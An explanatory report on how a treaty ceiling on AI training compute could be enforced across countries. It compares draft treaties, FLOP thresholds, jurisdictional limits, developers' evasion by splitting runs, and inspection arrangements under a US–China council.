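# Enforcing a Compute Limit Across Many Countries

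## What a compute limit is and who could enforce one

A compute limit is a proposed ban on training any artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. Since 2023, several research groups have drafted international agreements around such a limit. Most of the drafters want to prevent or at least delay superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, because they doubt that anyone could control it. The chips needed to train models above the limit are located in many countries, and each country's inspectors and police can reach only the chips within its borders.

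An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training means repeatedly adjusting the weights while the model works through text, images or practice problems, until its outputs improve. Developers usually start with one long run on general data, then refine the model in shorter rounds, known as post-training. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, nearly all of it done on AI chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Thousands of these chips often run in one data centre. In this field, "compute" means both the arithmetic and the chips that do it.

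Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on numbers with a decimal point. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the total for a training run to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, the speed of the chips, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), is the speedometer reading. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, performs about 989 trillion operations a second, and an H100-equivalent is any mixture of hardware with that combined speed. Sixteen H100s together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At full speed, they would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, a one followed by 24 zeros. At half speed, a more realistic figure, they would take about four years.

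### Why the proposals count computation

The drafters would prefer to limit dangerous ability itself. But nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late, according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence. A developer can, however, estimate the computation for a training run before starting it, and an outsider with access to the chips can check the estimate.

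Governments can control hardware much more easily than data and algorithms, which are files that anyone can copy across a border. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, argues that advanced AI requires large amounts of compute, that the installations are big enough to notice, and that a government can count chips or withhold them. The board is a panel of outside scientists who advise the Secretary-General, and its views are not the UN's official position. Chip production is also concentrated in a few firms. According to the board, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Ownership of the chips is more spread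 out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and many governments host these chips, while only a few host the factories.

Computation is a rough measure of danger. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation. MIRI cites an estimate that the amount required falls about threefold every year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. At a threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models each year. Computation used in post-training and inference also adds ability, in ways that researchers understand less well.

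Regulators would also have to agree on what to count. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training arithmetic on shorter numbers, so a lawyer could argue from the literal definition that such a run does not count at all. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre counts nearly all the computation that leads to a model, including data preparation. If a developer uses a large model to produce training material for a small one, the small one's total includes the large one's. Two national regulators using these definitions could disagree about whether the same run broke the limit.

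### Thresholds that trigger duties

Some laws already include FLOP thresholds. In those described here, developers who reach a threshold take on duties, but none of these laws forbids a training run.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to a class of models "with systemic risk". The European Commission can amend that threshold, which was still 10^25 in its *Article 51*, a text current to July 2026. Under a recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The developer must also track and report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes legal uncertainty about the scope of that duty, and suggests that this may be partly why OpenAI did not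 report one incident.

California's figure is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers models trained with more than that amount. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Developers of such models must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the law also sets up incident reporting and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented the law as filling a gap left by the federal government. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same figure, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office.

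A crude threshold is acceptable when it only decides which developers a regulator questions. Pistillo and colleagues defend compute thresholds as a filter that should lead to closer scrutiny and never serve as an end in itself. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has some extra paperwork. By contrast, a compute limit bans harmless models just above it, allows dangerous ones just below it, and gives developers who want to exceed it a strong reason to hide. The proposals therefore tend to combine a limit with a much lower reporting threshold, above which developers must declare what they are doing.

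### The proposed ceilings

Four recent plans set a compute ceiling, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest. The FLOP figures in the table come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column is calculated by division and assumes that chips run at their full rated speed. At half speed, its values would double.

| Plan | Ceiling on training | Lower threshold | H100-equivalents needed to reach the ceiling in 100 days |
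|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | about 120 |
| Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | none given | about 1,200 |
| *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensing) | about 120,000 |
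| Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, by Aguirre (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (reporting) | about 120,000 |

The two papers differ on whether the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the second row is a strict limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an example, from other regulatory proposals, of an initial ceiling that brings closer scrutiny when a developer crosses it. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit. Since Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, the group may well have intended a strict limit.

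The lowest proposed ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, comes from MIRI's team and is less than the compute used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using older models like these, but nobody could train another on that scale. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars, which many organisations could afford. The team also wants to ban any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. MIRI defends the low ceiling by comparing it to braking in fog when you know there is a cliff somewhere ahead. It concedes that the choice is still a gamble, since 10^24 FLOP might be enough to train a dangerous model.

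Aguirre intends his higher limit only as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and relies on legal liability and licensing for powerful systems below that limit. He also proposes a speed limit for running a model of 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Nobody has derived any of these limits from a known danger point, because nobody knows where that point lies. Andrea Miotti has put his name to proposals at both ends of the range. His own treaty draft bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* allows a thousand times as much.

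The choice of ceiling greatly affects how many companies and countries enforcement must cover. A ceiling of 10^27 concerns only the few companies that can gather a hundred thousand chips or more, and the countries that host those chips. A cluster of a few hundred chips could violate a ceiling of 10^24, and far more countries could host one, knowingly or not.

### Who may enforce a rule, and where

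International law treats making a rule and enforcing it as separate powers. A state may legislate about conduct abroad if it has some real connection to that conduct, such as the nationality of the company or an effect on the state's own market. The EU AI Act reaches foreign developers in this way, wherever their chips are located. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act applies to models placed on the EU market, but not to research and prototyping before that point. Aguirre's plan would reach further. The US government would begin by asking every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there to halt oversized runs.

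A state may not enforce its laws inside another state without that state's consent, so its officers may not search a building, seize equipment or arrest anyone there. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this principle in 1927, in the *Lotus* case between France and Turkey, and it still holds. After Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the UN Security Council declared that such acts affect a state's sovereignty and asked Israel to make reparation, although hardly anyone disputed that Eichmann should stand trial.

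Suppose a company from one country rents chips in a second and employs engineers in a third. The company's home government can fine it, and the third country can question the engineers. Only the second country, the host state, can send someone into the data centre to inspect the machines or cut the power. The other two can put pressure on the company or the host state by freezing assets at home, closing their markets or refusing to sell more chips, as the United States does through export controls.

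States that join a treaty can agree in advance to admit inspectors from a monitoring body, an international organisation that gathers declarations, visits sites and reports violations. The body has only the access its members have granted, and none in a non-party, a country that has not joined. Member governments normally have to act on its findings, using their own courts and police. The UN Security Council can impose binding measures on an unwilling state, but the United States and China, which Scher and colleagues describe as the centers of most frontier AI development, can each veto them.

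The plans rely on states for enforcement. Under Miotti's draft, each state would ban training above the limit within its territory and report its own large concentrations of chips. The parties promise only to negotiate a protocol on outside investigators in good faith. *Keep the Future Human* makes the "jurisdictions hosting AI systems" responsible for the hard limits. It also foresees an international agency that would agree on limits, which would then take legal force in the signatory countries. According to a summary of Scher's agreement, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, monitoring and enforcement would also rely on states' existing assets and legal frameworks.

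Aguirre thinks technology could do much of the enforcement work that would otherwise fall to national police. Chips could carry locks that require regular permission from a remote authority, and a few manufacturers could then help enforce the limit wherever their chips ended up. He argues that the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more cautious, and expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to develop and spread across enough of the world's compute. It reports that expert opinion on a version good enough for use between states ranges from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even if the locks work, governments still have to require them and deal with anyone who breaks them.

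### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No treaty limits compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist, and diplomats have spent the past few months on more modest measures.

The most important contacts for a compute limit are between the United States and China. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*; China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described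 a further understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's November report, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. An incident channel could help the two governments avoid misreading an accident, but inspecting each other's data centres would need a very different agreement, which neither side has announced.

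A wider group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's report that month, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, noted that the text contains no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

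On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He asked them to do so within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

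## Why dividing enforcement among countries weakens it

If governments agreed on a compute limit, each would enforce it mainly at home. That division could weaken the limit. Each authority might see too little of a training run to recognise a violation. Developers might choose the country with the least careful regulator, and governments might relax enforcement to attract data centres. When three or four countries are connected to the same run, each might leave enforcement to the others. Nobody has enforced a compute limit yet, so these concerns rest on reasoning, laboratory games and evidence from other fields of regulation.

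### Lawful shares of an unlawful run

A hypothetical treaty limits each training run to 10^25 FLOP, and each member state requires a report on any training within its borders that uses more than 10^24 FLOP. One developer spreads a single run over twelve countries, using 9 × 10^23 FLOP in each. Every share is 10% below the reporting threshold, so the twelve national regulators correctly record no violation. But the total is 12 × 9 × 10^23 = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 8% above the limit.

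Each site in this example would need about 105 H100s at full speed for 100 days, or about 210 at half speed. According to Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, companies already train some models across several data centres, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, though it is less certain how well this works over long distances. They use the term "compute structuring" for deliberately dividing a run to stay below a threshold. They discuss dividing runs among cloud companies rather than countries, but the arithmetic is the same. They expect this to be difficult to detect unless the companies share information, and are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

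Cloud companies already have much of the necessary information, because they record how many chips each customer uses and for how long so they can bill for it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that each company's records cover only its own services and leave out chips that developers own themselves. A regulator could have accurate records from every provider in the country and still not know that they describe one twelfth of a larger computation.

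The gap between the limit and the reporting threshold determines how many countries a developer would need to split a run across to avoid reporting it. In the invented treaty, the limit is ten times the threshold, so the run needs at least eleven countries. Scher and colleagues and *A Narrow Path* both set the lower threshold at a hundredth of the limit. Even if countries applied those thresholds only to their own share of a run, a developer would need more than a hundred countries, which is hardly practical. However, a lower threshold also requires developers to declare many more harmless runs. The protection also depends on each country adding up all of a run's computation inside its borders. If a country judged each site separately, it could contain several unreported shares.

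Rules about hardware provide a second check. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow at most 16 H100s in one place outside monitored facilities, so a state hosting 105 together would have to declare them, whatever they were computing.

Another remedy is to place the duty on the developer instead of the host. The EU and California count the computation behind a model wherever the chips are, so an honest developer in the example would report all 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which would solve the problem. But Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. A dishonest developer could declare a smaller total. Each host state could check its own share, but it would not know which other shares to add.

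### Counting by different rules

An authority that received all twelve figures would still need them in the same units. As discussed earlier, a literal reader of Miotti's draft might leave operations on shorter numbers out of the count. Scher and colleagues solve this fairly simply by counting either the actual number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

Countries would find it harder to agree on what counts as one run. Suppose that, under the same limit of 10^25 FLOP, a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in one country, then refines it with another 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a second country. A regulator who adds later training to the total, as California does, would get 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and find a violation, while one who treats each stage as a separate run would find none.

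Scher and colleagues treat the stages separately, but they set a much lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. This ceiling also covers any further training of a model that predates the agreement. They chose this rule because between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. However, the ceiling applies to each post-training run, and the articles that define and impose it contain no rule for adding successive rounds together. The monitoring body could add them itself because it would receive reports of all rounds above 10^22 FLOP, but two national regulators who each saw only one round could not.

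Definitions of hardware differ even more. Ansari notes that President Biden's revoked order covered cloud companies with clusters that had very fast internal connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. That speed corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, roughly 6,000 times the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow without monitoring. They also count chips as one cluster if they work together on the same task, even at separate sites. Under a rule based only on location, those chips would count as separate clusters, each perhaps below the threshold.

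A treaty could settle most of these questions with a single set of definitions. But the definitions would have to change as training methods changed, and every government would then need to update its rules at about the same time.

### The least careful host

In what economists call a weakest-link problem, the protection everyone shares equals the smallest effort any participant makes, so one careless participant can undo everyone else's work. If q₁ to qₙ are the efforts of n countries, the shared protection is Q = min(q₁, …, qₙ). Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, trace the idea to the economist Jack Hirshleifer and apply it to Covid-19. Each country's payoff is its benefit from Q minus the cost of its own effort. Effort above the minimum costs money but adds no protection, so a country does best by matching the lowest effort among the others, up to the level it would have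 chosen alone.

Not every international problem works like this. The economist Scott Barrett, in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), contrasts disease eradication with cuts in greenhouse gases. If a disease survives in one country, it can spread back to all the others. With greenhouse gases, only total emissions matter, so a country that does nothing makes the result worse but does not cancel what the others have done.

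Whether a compute limit resembles eradication or emissions depends on its purpose. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, which they argue cannot be allowed to happen "even once". They compare their draft with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining and North Korea did so after leaving. By the reasoning of Scher and colleagues, a ban on superintelligence with four such failures would be worthless. If the purpose is only to slow developers or reduce the number of dangerous models, every well-policed country contributes something. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) describes an intermediate case, called "weaker-link", in which the smallest contributions matter most but the others also count.

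Scher and colleagues deliberately set their ceiling below the level at which they expect danger, so a run 8% above it would probably do little harm. The weakest-link model fits a large violation that nobody stops, or a series of smaller ones. It also applies only if a developer can get enough chips working in the lax country, which depends partly on export controls.

Smallpox shows that countries can solve a weakest-link problem, but the incentives were unusually good. Barrett reports that eradication cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease and has saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The last country with smallpox had a strong incentive to eliminate it, because it could then stop vaccinating. With a compute limit, the last country outside might have the opposite incentive, because it alone could have the most capable models if every other country complied.

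This objection is much weaker if the government in question fears superintelligence itself. Scher and colleagues call the race "lose-lose", and a government that agreed would not want to win it. The remaining danger would come from mistakes and mistrust. But a government that saw superintelligence mainly as a military or commercial prize would want to exceed the limit while everyone else obeyed it. Economic theory cannot determine which kind of government a treaty would face.

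Mistakes and mistrust can be enough to undermine cooperation even when everyone would gain from it, judging by experiments that Caparrós and Finus describe. Players each chose a number from 1 to 7, and their earnings depended on their own number and the lowest in the group. If everyone chose 7, each earned 130 points. Someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned only 10, whereas choosing 1 guaranteed 70. Over repeated rounds, the average choice fell below 2, and the lowest choice quickly approached 1.

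Caparrós and Finus explain this by the risk that at least one country fails, which grows with the number of countries. If each of eleven other countries has an independent 5% chance of failing to enforce a limit, there is a 43% chance that at least one fails. A cautious government might then decide that its own strict enforcement would be wasted.

The outcome improved when players could, by unanimous consent, form a team that bound its members to the lowest number any of them proposed. The lowest number in the group was then typically between 4 and 7. In another experiment, groups also did better when they could exclude careless members. Where countries have unequal interests, Caparrós and Finus calculate that the keenest would have to pay the most reluctant ones to join. A treaty with such payments could be stable, especially if one or two members care much more than the rest.

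Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, report a more encouraging result, that people shirked least under weakest-link rules. Their players moved in turn, which may explain part of the difference, since a player who can see what others have done faces less risk. If so, good verification would not only catch cheats but also help honest governments stay honest. But laboratory players are a weak guide to governments, and in the games that Caparrós and Finus describe, nobody could profit from keeping the group's number low.

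### Would countries compete to be lax?

A country might also enforce the limit weakly on purpose, to attract business. In Barrett's account of pollution, strict countries raise costs for their own industry, so production moves to laxer countries and emissions there go up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists competitive pressure between states among the main reasons researchers prefer international agreements to national rules.

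The EU may offer a small-scale example. Its members are setting up regulatory sandboxes, national schemes in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. All the schemes come under the same AI Act, but *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will exploit differences in how countries run them when choosing where to apply. If the prediction is right, a shared legal text will not be enough to stop companies from seeking out the country that suits them best.

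Evidence from environmental regulation seriously challenges the assumption that businesses always move to avoid rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a polemic against deregulation by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. Abiri also argues that clear rules attract investment, because companies dislike uncertainty about their liability.

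Manufacturers' average response to pollution rules is weak evidence of what a company determined to train above a compute limit would do. An environmental rule usually makes a product more expensive, and most companies pay and carry on. A compute limit bans the product, so such a company has no legal way to proceed in any country with strict rules.

But few companies would be in that position, especially under a high ceiling. Most data centres could go on running existing models, and the treaty would affect them mainly through declarations and inspections. Countries are therefore more likely to compete over how often inspectors come and how well they keep secrets than over the ceiling. That competition would still matter, because infrequent inspections and strong secrecy would also appeal to a developer with something to hide. Lax rules would not be enough for a very large run, though, because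 it also needs a lot of power. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, and few places can supply that quickly.

Politicians may also loosen rules because they believe their country is in a race, whether or not companies would leave. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual states, though the measure never became law. Abiri recounts that supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. That argument did not depend on evidence that companies were leaving.

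Large markets could instead strengthen enforcement. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies admit only AI services that meet verifiable safety standards, so that developers everywhere would have to meet those standards to make money. The ozone treaty similarly combined trade restrictions on non-members with payments to poorer members. But exclusion from a market only deters developers who want to sell there, and it would do little to stop a government from training a model for its own use.

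### Three countries and one training run

Even when no country is especially lax, it can be unclear which one should act. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Only the country hosting the chips can go in and stop the run, but it may know the least about it. It may see only that a foreign customer has rented a few hundred chips, and have no obvious reason to investigate unless the other two countries share what they learn from the company's accounts and the employee.

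A fourth country may also have a say, because the company that runs the data centre is often foreign. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2025) explains that several governments can have valid legal claims over one site, but that a claim gives real control only if the government can enforce it, the company cooperates or the states involved have an agreement. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data held abroad. An American cloud company might therefore have to give US authorities records from a data centre in Kenya. Those records could reveal a violation, but Kenyan officials would still have to take any action at the site.

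Scher and colleagues try to prevent states from leaving enforcement to one another in Article VIII of their draft agreement, which concerns research that could lead to superintelligence. Under its fourth paragraph, parties must not assist prohibited research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it or by providing controlled chips. In the three-country case, the home state would have to stop the company's funding, the second state would have to stop the employee's work, and the host state would have to stop the hosting. Because these duties are separate, a state that did nothing would violate the agreement even if the other two had also done nothing.

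The FLOP ceiling itself, however, is in Article IV, where each state promises not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" carry out a run above the limit. That article has no similar list of ways to assist, so a host state could argue that the foreign company had carried out the run and the local data centre had only rented out machines. Other parts of the draft make this a weak excuse, since Article I obliges states to prevent the development of superintelligence within their borders and Article V requires them to declare large groups of chips. Still, repeating the list in Article IV would easily remove the argument.

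### The case for several authorities

A single world authority would have its own weaknesses. Its leaders could be corrupt, deceived or slow, and nobody else would be checking. Scher and colleagues therefore want the United States and China each to run their own verification alongside the monitoring body, which would have to give both countries all its information. This would provide redundancy, and they doubt that either country would rely on anyone else's conclusions.

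Several authorities can be much safer than one if their checks are independent and each sees the whole run. If three authorities each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a violation, the probability that at least one notices is 87.5%. If all three rely on the same declaration from the developer, that probability stays close to 50%. The twelve regulators in the invented example provide no redundancy, because each sees a different twelfth of the run. Dividing oversight this way could be less safe than having one authority.

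Detection also has an advantage over prevention, because a single intelligence service that discovers an illegal run can warn everybody. Barrett calls this a best-shot problem, in which the largest effort decides the outcome, and notes that one country will often do all the work itself if it benefits enough. The United States had enough to gain from polio vaccines to justify developing them alone. But other countries are then tempted to do nothing, and Harrison and Hirshleifer found the most free-riding under best-shot rules. Smaller states might leave the searching to the United States and China, which would work only as long as both kept searching and neither agreed to overlook what the other was doing. After a discovery, the host state would still have to act or let another country in.

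The concentration of hardware is another reason for optimism. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States hosts about 54% of the world's computing capacity. In their own sample of 775 projects elsewhere, American companies run 48% by investment value. Together, these figures suggest that the US government has some legal hold over roughly three quarters of the world's capacity. This estimate is rough because it covers all kinds of data centres, uses money as a stand-in for computing power and relies on data that ends in 2024. Richardson and colleagues also could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, and they warn that Chinese facilities are probably under-represented. Still, the estimate suggests that a handful of governments could do most of the enforcement.

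How much that helps depends on how low the compute limit is. Suppose that careful governments controlled 99% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, and that each chip matched an H100. The remaining 1% would be about 200,000 chips. At half their peak speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take all of them almost four months. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 240 of them, roughly one in 800, for 100 days.

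## How draft treaties divide the work between countries and a central body

No government has tried out any of the draft treaties, so they show only what their drafters think enforcement would need. Scher and colleagues match their articles to older agreements, mostly on arms control, but they add that a precedent shows only that a mechanism is politically and practically feasible, and that the mechanism may still fail with AI.

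The draft treaties by Scher and colleagues and by Miotti both ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but they divide enforcement differently. Miotti leaves nearly all of it to national governments and postpones the creation of a central agency. Scher and colleagues would immediately create a monitoring body, the Coalition Technical Body, under an Executive Council whose initial members would be the United States and China.

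| Task | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Each state reports its own large concentrations to "relevant international authorities" | Each state sends a register to the Technical Body |
| Approving training below the ceiling | Each state, under its own safety rules | An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site |
| Receiving intelligence | Other parties, and the UN Security Council when a state suspects a violation | The Technical Body, which passes everything to the United States and China |
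| Ordering inspections | Nobody, until the parties negotiate a protocol | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Punishing violations | Each state at home; no penalties for states themselves | Each state at home; against states, the Executive Council or any party acting alone |

### A ban now and an agency later

Miotti's treaty would enter into force soon after a second country ratified it. Each party would then have to prohibit AI systems above the ceiling, regulate developers working between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, and regularly test an emergency plan for halting a dangerous run. Those developers would have to show that they were following safeguards, such as outside audits and information security, but would not need any foreign official's approval.

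The parties to the draft treaty would only promise to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency. If the negotiations succeeded, the agency would verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and do its own research on powerful AI. It could also lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Until the agency existed, the parties would review the threshold at yearly meetings in Geneva.

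This order would get a treaty into force quickly, but it would leave gaps between national regulators. The draft sets no threshold for the "large concentrations" of hardware that states must report, so one government might report every cluster of a hundred chips and another only its biggest data centres. If a developer split a training run among twelve countries, no official would be responsible for adding up the compute used in each. A government that suspected a violation could take it to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members could veto a response.

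Miotti's ban also covers possessing and using models, not only training them. Many models above the ceiling are already public, so national police would have to look for copies of model files as well as for data centres. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing existing models to stay in use.

### A council of two

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council of two countries appoints the head of the Technical Body, sets its budget and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The drafters kept the Council small because no agreement would be viable without both countries, and because a few members can change the rules faster than many. Other countries could join the Council later.

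Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, any training run above 10^22 FLOP, in any member country, would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present in the data centre. The state would first have to give the Technical Body the code, an estimate of the total computation and supervised access to the training data. The developer could use only methods from an approved list. These inspectors would have more access than those under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, who had to stay outside the factories. American inspectors checked the trucks leaving a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah (AMC Insights, Uppsala University, 2026).

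The Technical Body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt work such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above the ceiling, unless the United States or China objected.

Sixteen H100s can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares that many chips to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. A French or Indian university could therefore need permission from both the US and Chinese governments for a fairly ordinary experiment.

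The vetoes can favour caution or work against it. Either power can block a training run or an increase in the ceiling. Either can also block a challenge inspection of a suspected site, or a reduction in the ceiling to keep pace with better algorithms. The Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, can tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

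Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an amendment would bind every party as soon as the United States and China agreed on it, so other countries would take on the duties of membership with little say in the rules. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares most of that draft's wording but spreads power more widely. Each party would have one vote in a general conference, and a single objection could defeat an amendment, though a council majority could still update the technical thresholds. This would give smaller countries more reason to join and the United States and China less.

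### The 16-chip rule

Inspectors can supervise training only in places they know about. Scher and colleagues therefore want any group of AI chips above their 16-H100 limit to be in a facility that the host state has declared to the Technical Body. Chips belong to one group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines together carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a task. A group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s, also falls under the rule, even if its chips are slower. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would trigger the rule.

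The host state would do most of the searching. Its officials would compile a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it regularly. They could use sales records, interview data-centre technicians and send in the police if they suspected concealment. Foreign inspectors would accompany them and check the results, and the Technical Body would have to approve any later transfer of chips. A large data centre could stay in place under the same owner. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do already.

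The rule limits speed so that an illegal run would take too long to be practical. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. That is shorter than the four years given earlier because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. They describe such a run as only "somewhat impractical" and say that the limit might have to fall to eight H100s.

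The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. If it were 160, an unmonitored group of chips could reach the compute ceiling in about ten weeks. A much lower limit would affect hobbyists, whereas few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Smaller groups of chips are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100, so the rule covers many sites that they doubt governments could reliably find.

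The 16-H100 limit would also go out of date. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed by two-thirds each year, the equivalent limit falls to about five H100s after one year, fewer than two after two and less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is a large part of their case for also banning research that makes training more efficient. Each country would need an agency to enforce that ban at home. The chip limit would therefore depend on a ban that is harder to verify, because a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to notice than a data centre.

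The draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, and relies more on automated monitoring there. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members might see this as unfair. The exception also gives governments a reason to call more of their sites sensitive.

### When one power refuses an inspection

Any party could request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory, even if the other had found a suspicious building there. No other country could do this. If the two agreed to inspect a site in Brazil, for example, Brazil would have to admit the inspectors within a day, even if it objected.

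The consensus rule seems to weaken punishment too. After finding a violation, the Council could demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. But the rule covers all the Council's "proactive" decisions, so the Council probably could not find either of its members in violation unless that member agreed.

Scher and colleagues reply that neither power would have to rely on the Council, because each would verify compliance itself, using its own intelligence services and all the Technical Body's data. Both would also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensing, which arms-control treaties call national technical means.

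The veto would matter little for declared facilities, because monitoring there would be continuous and would not need a Council vote. It would matter more for undeclared ones. Satellites might reveal a building with a large power supply, but not what the chips inside were computing. A whistleblower might reveal that, and the draft would offer whistleblowers asylum, but nobody can count on one coming forward.

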